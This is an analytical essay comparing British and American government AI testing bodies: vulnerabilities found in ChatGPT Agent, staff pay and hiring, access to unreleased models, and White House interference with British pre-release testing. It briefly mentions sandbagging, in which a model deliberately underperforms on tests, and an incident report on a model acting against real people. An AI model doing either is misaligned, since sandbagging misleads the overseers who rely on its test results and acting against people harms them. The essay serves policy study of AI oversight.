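A test is most useful if somebody fixes what it finds. The UK institute has reported dozens of vulnerabilities, which is encouraging, but that figure comes from the government, and finding a weakness doesn't mean the company removed it. Developers' own accounts are better evidence because they require developers to admit that their product had a flaw.

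In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI said the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. The UK institute published its own account of its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic the same week.

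These cases suggest that both bodies can find faults that a well-funded company has missed. The American case is more surprising because the centre employed so few people. It also involved close examination of an American product, with the company's help, which led to a repair. The centre's public evaluations of Chinese models do not show this kind of work.

Retraining a model can bring back a weakness that had been fixed. OpenAI now checks for this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it tested whether methods that internal and external testers had previously found for getting around safeguards worked on the new model. It reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers probably deserve some credit, but OpenAI had also introduced new training methods, so it is impossible to say how much.

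None of this proves that government testers were necessary. OpenAI might have found the same flaws itself a month later, or a private security firm might have. The fixes depended on a tester with access and a company willing to listen, and didn't require anyone to publish an evaluation.

### Breadth, speed and depth

The US centre's published evaluations cover more subjects than the UK institute's. Its work on GLM-5.2 alone covered mathematics, science, software, hacking, hijacking and questions about biology. Six of the UK institute's seven reports concern hacking or unsanctioned attacks, and the seventh concerns misaligned behaviour. None is about chemical or biological weapons, although these are among the institute's priorities. The institute may have many results that are too sensitive to publish.

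The UK institute's other research is much broader than its reports on named models. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It has also compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and studied 177,000 AI agent tools to learn what people use them for. The table omits this work because it was about AI in general. The sandbagging study might be more useful than another score to a government deciding whether to trust next year's test results.

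The UK institute took six days to publish on Claude Mythos Preview, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven. The US centre took 36 days to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking and 31 on GLM-5.2, although it finished the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days before publishing it (CAISI, 2026). The comparison slightly favours the UK institute, because a tester with early access can begin before the public announcement, while a tester of a downloadable Chinese model usually has to wait until it can be downloaded. The joint assessment was quick partly because it was narrow. It used a single benchmark to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, which made that estimate less certain than the estimates for other models.

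The UK institute has tested hacking in much more depth than the US centre. It has tracked this skill since 2023, starting with simple conversations and moving on to simulated network attacks with dozens of steps. It ran most models ten times on one of these networks, The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The US centre has also built good tests, including PortBench and a private test of hijacking, but it has published no simulated network. A team of specialists needs months to design and maintain such a network, so the difference in money and staff probably matters most here.

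Counting reports gives the seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 the same weight as Zero Energy and leaves out the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent. The count would also be easy to inflate. Chinese companies frequently release downloadable models, and either body could run each one through public benchmarks and publish the scores within days, without building new tests or seeing a model before its release.

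## Whether pay and hiring rules built the UK team

The UK institute could build Zero Energy because people with the necessary skills had agreed to work for the government. It did not match industry salaries to recruit them, contrary to a common explanation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government "despite offering lower salaries than the private sector", and its job adverts support their account.

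### A civil service salary plus an allowance

The institute pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute's page for applicants, the allowance is part of their pay and they can spend it as they like. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to each person's pension, but nothing on the allowance.

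The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models, lists the full pay scale. Applications closed on 30 September 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £13,700 |
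| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

At Level 7 the allowance makes up almost half the salary. If the pension contribution applied to the whole £145,000, it would be about £42,000, nearly twice what it is now.

Total pay has not risen for at least two years. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised jobs at Levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000, the same range it offered in 2026. The base salary in 2024 was £54,710, so the institute has since raised the base and cut the allowance by the same amount. This has given staff better pensions, but inflation has reduced what their salaries will buy.

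### Which gaps the allowance closed

Level 5 is the easiest level to compare with the rest of the civil service. The AI Security Institute's *Delivery Manager* advertises a middle-ranking Grade 7 job in another AI unit of what was then the same department. The job pays £58,040 to £64,995 in London, and newcomers normally start at the bottom of the range. The Level 5 base salary falls within that range, and the allowance takes the total to about 80% more. This comparison slightly overstates the institute's pay advantage, because a delivery manager is not a technical specialist and the government has a separate pay framework for digital staff.

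The institute caps pay for staff below its senior leaders at £145,000, which The New York Times converted to about $195,000. NIST caps the pay of its scientists and engineers in Washington at $197,200 (NIST, 2026).

AI companies pay far more than either. In January 2026 Anthropic was offering £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares, for an AI safety researcher in London. It reposted the job that year at £260,000 to £370,000, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. In the United States, OpenAI pays workers an average of $1.5 million in shares, not counting salary, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

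| Job | In pounds | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 7 manager, London | £58,040–£64,995 | $78,000–$87,000 |
| UK institute, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$155,000 |
| UK institute, ceiling below senior leaders | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| NIST scientist or engineer, ceiling in Washington | £147,000 | $197,200 |
| Anthropic safety researcher, London, before shares | £250,000–£270,000 | $336,000–$363,000 |
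| OpenAI employee, average value of shares alone | £1.1 million | $1.5 million |

(Conversions use the newspaper's exchange rate.)

The allowance closed the gap between British and American government pay. Without it, a Level 7 researcher would earn £74,605, about half of NIST's ceiling. AI companies still pay much more. Even with an allowance of £70,000, the institute would have to pay that researcher another £105,000 a year to match the bottom of Anthropic's first range.

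NIST can offer about the same £145,000 as the UK institute, which is a serious problem for the salary explanation. If that salary had been enough to build the British team, NIST should have been able to build a similar one. In December 2025 NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at the US centre, with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. The bottom of that range is about £90,000, the middle of Level 4 in the UK.

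Pay may still help explain the institute's hiring, because the same salary is probably more attractive in London than in San Francisco, where the US centre has an office and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Anthropic told applicants for its London job that it was prioritising San Francisco and might not reply unless they were an unusually strong fit. A researcher who wants to stay in London may therefore have fewer lucrative offers to turn down. But the institute also attracts people who could work in California. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco, and The New York Times reported that many of his colleagues had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages.

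The UK has more room to negotiate pay for its most senior posts. AISI's *Research Director*, an advert from 2025, gives the usual range for senior technical staff but adds that the institute would consider a higher salary for this post. NIST's pay table caps supervisors at the same $197,200 as everyone else. NIST can, in principle, pay outside experts more. Its *2026 expert and consultant daily wages* (2026) lists standard rates of about $349 to $630 a day and allows managers to justify a higher one to match what the expert earns in the private sector. But managers normally offer the lowest rate for the grade, and a consultant paid by the day is a poor substitute for a permanent head of research.

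### Permission to skip open competition

British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, under rules that the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute approached the regulator in 2024. The people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, and open competition could not fill posts nearly that quickly.

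The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. For highly paid posts, a department usually asks the Commission to approve each person. With the institute, the Commission instead tried out "class approvals", in which it approved several appointments of a certain type before the institute had identified the candidates. In return, the institute had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions the department could make and extended the scheme to other organisations.

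The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments between April and October 2025, 15 of them at the institute. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director in the senior civil service. The institute's 15 include the heads of testing and alignment, but also several software and research engineers. If a department could pay such salaries only to managers, it would have to make its best engineers managers or lose them.

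The US centre can also bypass the usual hiring rules. In 2026 NIST advertised for a cyber expert under "direct-hire authority", which it can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. This authority lets NIST hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. NIST also used it to advertise for a research scientist. The British exceptions were probably essential for hiring quickly, but they do not explain why the British team grew so much larger than the American one.

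The two bodies seem to judge applicants differently. After an initial sift, a candidate for the UK red team can expect a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a conversation with the institute's leaders. These six stages test whether someone can do the work, though they seem slow for an organisation trying to compete with one-week hiring.

NIST starts with applicants' résumés and reads only the first two pages. Its human resources office checks whether applicants meet the formal requirements before the hiring manager chooses among them. For the research scientist's job, these requirements include a record of peer-reviewed research and experience that demonstrates "Customer Service". The cyber expert needs a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a degree with enough mathematics, statistics and computing, so even a brilliant hacker without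 a degree could not get the job. Neither job notice mentions a technical test, though the centre's scientists may well set one at interview.

### Citizenship and clearance

The AI Security Institute and NIST differ more clearly in their nationality rules than in pay. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Only its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's usual nationality requirements. The institute can therefore compete for foreign researchers with Anthropic, which also sponsors visas.

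NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* requires employees of the US centre to be American citizens. A British counterpart of Davies could not lead its red team, regardless of their ability or how much money Congress provided. American AI companies recruit from all over the world, so the rule probably excludes many people with the right experience who already live near the centre's San Francisco office.

Secret work limits who can be hired in both countries. Members of the UK red team need only a basic check before they start, but the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires two years' residence. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* is a 2025 advert for chemical and biological researchers at the institute who can pass Developed Vetting, the most demanding level of clearance. According to the advert, this requirement largely restricts the jobs to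 UK nationals. Applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for at least ten years.

NIST wanted a cyber expert who already held a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, though its research scientist did not need one. Very few AI researchers have such a clearance, because most people get it by working for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors.

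The UK's willingness to hire foreigners therefore helps least with the secret work that best justifies a government laboratory, such as testing AI models for biological weapons risks. It helps more with breaking safeguards and building test software, which depend more on skill than on access to secrets.

### Tours of duty

All 15 of the institute's appointments on the Commission's list were temporary and lasted 24 months. The April 2024 advert offered posts of 12 to 24 months, and candidates could come on loan from another part of government or on secondment from an outside employer. Applicants under Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing must commit to at least 24 months at the institute, while a research director must commit to at least 12.

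Some staff told The New York Times that they thought of the job as a "tour of duty". A fixed term makes the pay gap easier to accept because researchers know roughly how much they are giving up and can return to industry afterwards. Over two years at Level 7, a researcher who could have joined Anthropic at £250,000 would give up at least £210,000 in salary, plus the shares. Secondees also have a job to go back to. However, the prospect of returning can create conflicts of interest.

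Short appointments also weaken one argument for employing testers, which is that the people who built a test will still be there when models beat it. The earliest appointments on the Commission's list end in April 2027. The institute will have to replace both its head of testing and its head of alignment that month unless it finds another way to keep them.

NIST can offer a longer stay, since it can extend both of its 2026 appointments to a total of four years without another competition. But the first year may be less secure, because NIST may require a one-year trial period, after which it must dismiss the employee unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". An American with a well-paid industry job might reasonably hesitate to leave it on those terms.

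### Leaders who left

The UK institute has lost most of the people who led it at the start. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the department's only researcher in frontier AI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced Ollie Ilott, the first director. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies. By November 2026 Beaumont had also left, and de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute.

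The institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung left her full-time posts in September 2026 "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Leung is still vice-chair and Irving is still an adviser, so the institute still has some access to their expertise.

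These departures are weak evidence of how long ordinary engineers stay, and a turnover rate for the whole staff would be better. But the institute published its results on Zero Energy two months after Leung stepped back, so it evidently did not depend on any one founder.

The US centre has had less time to recover between departures. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. An official described his appointment as interim from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head while he looked for a permanent one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it a delicate moment to be without a leader because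 the government was rethinking how it polices frontier models.

A higher salary cannot protect a director from dismissal, and it would not have made an interim post permanent. The turmoil may also have made it harder to recruit below director level, since scientists choosing an employer want to know who will be in charge and what the organisation will be doing in a year.

### What staff say drew them

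The first reason Irving gives in *Why I joined AISI* for taking a government job is that coordination is important and under-resourced. When he left, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute had excellent colleagues, its research fed unusually directly into policy, and senior officials wanted to understand AI. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Ian Hogarth, who sold his shares in Anthropic, called his own choice "expensive" and mentioned his mortgage.

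The institute's job adverts make a similar appeal, offering access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to pursue research without having to turn it into a product. Academics would struggle to get that model access or computing power, and company researchers may not have the same freedom.

This evidence calls for a little caution because Irving wrote both pieces partly to encourage others to apply, and people who turned the institute down over money had no reason to write about it. The New York Times described recruitment as a challenge even at current salaries.

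Pay probably works as a threshold. A researcher who cares about the mission may accept £145,000 instead of £250,000, but many would find it hard to accept £74,605, especially with a family to support in London. The allowance let such people take the job, but it does not explain why they wanted it or, since NIST can pay about as much, why the British team is so much bigger.

The US centre can offer some of the same attractions, since it also tests unreleased models, works with national security agencies and describes itself as a startup within government. But when NIST updated the centre's careers page on 30 September 2026, the page listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". In October the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, at least four of which invited people to express an interest rather than apply for a particular vacancy. NIST gave no reason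 for the pause, which may have been due to a lack of money, the search for a director or the plan to move senior officials to the White House.

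## Who decides which unreleased models are tested

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. That same week the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had the same staff, computers and hacking tests available for both models, but only OpenAI had submitted its model.

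A government can therefore build a good laboratory and still know little about an important new model. A bigger budget would not have helped the institute that week. NIST's approach would not have helped either, because a consortium also has to wait for its members to provide their models.

Both the UK institute and the US centre depend on voluntary agreements, because neither has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

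### What the developers have agreed to

NIST announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the two older partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda. The government had renegotiated them, so a change of administration can alter the terms even if no company leaves.

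The UK institute had already been testing models for more than a year when the government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The memoranda are not legally binding, and they cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services.

The American agreements are narrower and more explicit about early access, while the British institute relies more on its working relationships. Neither arrangement gives the testers much recourse if a developer decides not to share a model. Anthropic had a memorandum with the UK government when it launched Mythos 5.1, but the institute still did not get the model.

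Developers have had good reasons to cooperate anyway. They get free testing from people who know about real attackers, and they can fix faults before customers find them. These benefits kept the voluntary system working fairly well for almost three years.

### Four levels of access

Two testers who both have "access" to a model may be able to learn very different things about it.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | Example |
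|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary customers, and how hard its safeguards are to break | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| A version with safeguards off or relaxed | What the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| The model's internals | How the model produces its answers, and perhaps whether it is hiding an ability | Any downloadable model, such as Kimi K3 |
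| Information about training | How the developer made the model, and which risks appeared before it was finished | Some of what Anthropic shares with METR |

Mythos 5.1 shows why the difference between the first two levels matters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale and blocks some requests about biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive in those areas, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. From 1 September the UK institute could have tried to break Fable 5.1's safeguards, as any customer could. But customer access would not have let it properly measure what the model would do once those safeguards were broken, which is the purpose of its hacking tests.

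METR, the non-profit evaluator, did get access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the launch, through a connection to Anthropic's computers that also showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Customers get less access than this, but METR's assessment still relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The arrangement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

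In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The UK institute's researchers told The New York Times that they do not learn how companies train the top models. METR, a private American charity, seems to have seen more of Anthropic's work than the UK institute has, though the institute is the best-funded government tester.

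A tester with deeper access is not necessarily more independent. If a company supplies 212 scores, the tester must trust them or repeat some of the tests. A body with its own hacking range and ten days with the unfiltered model may know less about the company but have better evidence of what the model can do.

Downloadable models, such as China's GLM-5.2, are the exception, because anyone can study their internals without asking the developer. The UK institute's access to Chinese models is therefore more reliable than its access to models from the United States, the UK's closest ally.

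### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for the US government to access unreleased models. Before he signed it, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on the plan behind the order, under which intelligence and other agencies would review models (Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*).

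According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else.

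Secrecy limits overfitting, but it also hides the threshold from the public and prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation particularly objects to one official both setting and applying the standard. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from the developers, though their check would make a review slower and more expensive.

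The order made participation voluntary and ruled out turning it into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In practice, companies had less choice that month than "voluntary" implies. The US government temporarily banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the Commerce Department feared that people could get round their safeguards. About two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber security model (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

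By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from the two developers. The government has no power to compel testing, but it can harm the business of companies that refuse. It has just used export controls against one company, so it can expect others to take its requests seriously.

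A White House official said the government had finished the framework by its August deadline and was discussing next steps, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The administration has not published the framework. It covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it excludes models that anyone can download. That is a large omission if the aim is to learn what attackers will soon be able to use, although the US centre can test those models after their release.

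### Has testing moved away from NIST?

Authority over tests of models' hacking ability has moved from NIST to the NSA. In November 2024 the NSA joined a taskforce that NIST's testing centre had set up and chaired. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models can hack well enough to need special treatment. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which is a much smaller job than judging the models.

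The centre still has agreements with five large developers, and the order concerns hacking, so it does not obviously affect tests for chemical and biological risks. The centre also continued to publish after June, releasing assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, Kimi K3 in July.

Both of those are downloadable Chinese models, which the framework doesn't cover. The centre may also be helping with the classified tests of closed American models, but outsiders can't tell. I think NIST has kept its testers but lost the final say on the models and the risk that matter most to the White House. The reported plan to move some of the centre's senior officials to the White House also supports this.

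### The interruption in autumn 2026

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, it emerged that the White House wanted the UK institute to wait its turn. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, so the table lists the evidence for each part.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic's own announcement |
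| About 3 September | The UK institute tests GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI releases that week | Press reports, then the institute's own results on 28 September |
| By 9 September | News emerges that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; the institute's director has acknowledged it |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Public launches, but no confirmation of whether the institute saw the models first |
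| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision | A newspaper report, without immediate comment from the White House or the companies |
| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says early testing will continue | A minister speaking on the record |

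The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. Politico reported the request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would comment.

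The White House gave two reasons through the unnamed official. It wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them, and the first government to use it can start fixing its systems sooner. The official also said that the US reviewed every new frontier model first "because they're American companies", which is more a claim to priority than an argument about safety.

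Anthropic appears to have complied. It said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible. But nobody has published the request or said when Anthropic received it, so it is not certain that this is why the company withheld the model on 1 September. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models, but Politico and Reuters describe a request, which a company could in principle refuse.

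OpenAI's position is less clear. It let the UK institute test GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, which seems inconsistent with a policy covering every frontier model. US agencies may have already finished testing Astra, or OpenAI may not have received the request by then.

The facts about the models of 22 September are also uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, and said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That is a plausible reading of Politico's report, but neither company confirmed it. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed.

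Even a request to let the Americans test first could have ended pre-release testing in Britain. The US review of a covered model can last 30 days, and the UK institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. If a developer released its model as soon as the US review ended, the UK institute would only start testing on the day of release.

Seventeen days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now share models with the UK institute before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Sharing is voluntary. Narayan said that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying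 on other people's technology (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

OpenAI, at least, has cooperated since then by letting the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off.

### British skill or American jurisdiction

The episode supports two quite different accounts of how the UK gets its access.

On one account, the institute earned its access to unreleased models by finding faults that developers wanted to know about. No British law ever required Anthropic or OpenAI to send it their models, but both did so for years. The institute's reputation also gave Narayan something to bargain with, since a minister has a better case for access when American officials also use the institute's results, as they did with Kimi K3. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits Narayan's lobbying behind the scenes for the reversal.

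The other account is that the country where the companies are based has the decisive power. A request from the White House was enough to make British access uncertain. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, had already described fears in Britain that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

The timing favours the second account. The institute was just as skilled on 1 September as on 11 October, so its skill cannot explain why access stopped and started again, but White House policy changed between those dates. Narayan himself gave a diplomatic explanation, crediting a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology bosses together.

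The US centre's small team got access to Claude Mythos Preview and has agreements with all the leading American developers. Being in the same country as the developers seems to get a small team access. But access alone did not give the centre the staff to build a range like Zero Energy.

The institute's skill still matters after that. It probably explains why the companies began sharing models with Britain and why the British government thought the access worth fighting for. I expect a less capable institute would have lost that access more quietly, and perhaps for longer.

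### Making access compulsory

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He meant that the state needs experts as well as laws. The comparison also counts against the current arrangement, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and the UK institute's experts have no equivalent right.

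A law requiring developers to submit their most capable models before release would free the institute from worrying that a developer might withhold its next model after an embarrassing result. It would also treat developers equally. At present, the institute may publish an unflattering report on a cooperating company's model, while a company that stays away avoids this.

It is hard to say what should trigger a testing requirement in British law. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in the UK would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. A developer could also avoid the law by withholding its models from the UK, leaving British companies without the best tools for defending themselves. The law would have more force against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it would be odd to apply the strictest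 rules to a developer based in Britain.

The European Union has gone further than Britain with its AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it leaves the same gap for unreleased models.

A British law could also conflict with US export controls. If the US government used them to forbid an American company from sharing a model abroad, as it did in June, the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and it would almost certainly obey its own government.

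Forcing developers to submit models might also make them less cooperative. The institute's testing depends on help that is hard to require by law, such as conversations with engineers and a version of the model without its safeguards. A company under legal orders could deliver the model on the last permitted day and answer questions through its lawyers. NIST's case for neutrality suggests that developers may also be more guarded with an institute that can compel them.

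This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a law could set a minimum and leave voluntary cooperation in place above it, and companies would still want to know about their own flaws. Jurisdiction is a more serious problem because Parliament can't solve it alone. In practice, only the US government could make access to the leading American models compulsory, and the June 2026 order rejects licensing. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, though his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

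The two governments could instead agree that neither would obstruct the other's testers. Their 2024 agreement to share access to models did not prevent the request in September. A new agreement would need a rule for when one side wants to test first, such as a limit on how long the other has to wait.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a planned AI bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Two years later the institute still depends on developers' consent. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but no bill on access accompanies that promise. The changes he was expected to announce in October were to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would tighten the rules for operators of critical infrastructure on reporting security breaches that involve AI, but would not affect whether a developer shares a model.

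In September, the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel put forward a more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. Monitoring would presumably require some power to inspect models, but backbench bills rarely become law without the government's support.

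Pressure for regulation is growing, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as a result. Prime Minister Burnham is putting more of his effort into diplomacy. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he told MPs on 30 November that he wanted a deal there on keeping AI under human control (The Straits Times). The United States is a member, so any G20 promise on access for foreign testers would need its agreement.

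## Whether the testers can publish and disagree

Access to a model benefits the public only if the testers can report what they find, including results that powerful people dislike. Developers may want to hide results that would hurt sales, and ministers may want to hide those that would alarm voters or upset an industry they are courting. Testers can be independent of developers but still controlled by ministers, or the reverse.

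### Shares, old jobs and new ones

Ian Hogarth removed the simplest conflict of interest at the UK institute by selling his Anthropic shares after he joined. Based on figures in The New York Times, Anthropic could soon be worth 225 times its value at the start of 2023, although new share issues will have diluted the gain for early investors. With that much money at stake, few people would have trusted a promise from Hogarth to be impartial about Anthropic.

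The institute recruits partly from AI companies, and a researcher may go easy on former colleagues. The prospect of a future job may influence researchers more, because many of the institute's posts last only 24 months and researchers may then apply to the companies they have been testing. Employers probably like to hire people who have found flaws in well-known models, so even a selfish researcher has a reason to look hard for them. But a future employer may also value discretion, which could discourage researchers from publishing what they find.

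The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started as the US centre's director, and his past job as a researcher at Anthropic seems to have counted against him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. If the worry had been a conflict of interest, the White House could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models. The centre also kept Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's model alignment team, as its head of AI safety. So the removal looks more like part of a quarrel with Anthropic than the application of a general rule.

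### Partners with something to sell

The UK institute does security research with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its public reports on closed models all cover those two companies' systems. The British government also wants the companies' help with public services and its new biosecurity laboratory, so ministers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

The institute has published unfavourable findings despite this cooperation. In its August 2026 incident report, it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the actions against real people. In September it published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still supplied a later model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute soon after the incident report, but the White House's request is a better explanation than resentment.

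For NIST, the clearest conflict of interest is at Scale AI, which built and ran the DualChem chemistry test. Meta owns part of Scale, and Scale sells services to AI companies and governments, so it could lose business if it gave a customer's model a low score. The government's advice on the scope of the test doesn't protect against lenient marking, but the centre could check the marks by rerunning a sample of the questions itself.

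Members of Congress raised a related worry when the American testing body was new. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* describes a letter to NIST's director from a group led by Frank Lucas, then the Republican chairman of the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat. The group complained of "self-referential findings" and a lack of rigorous critique in AI safety research. In such a small field, reviewers may be friends or business partners of the people who wrote the test.

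### What a company can keep out of a report

It is not publicly clear how much say a developer has over what either government publishes. The UK institute has said it leaves out proprietary information and gives developers its findings before release. A company can reasonably ask the institute to remove a trade secret or the details of a working attack. But a company could also call an embarrassing result proprietary, and readers would not know anything was missing.

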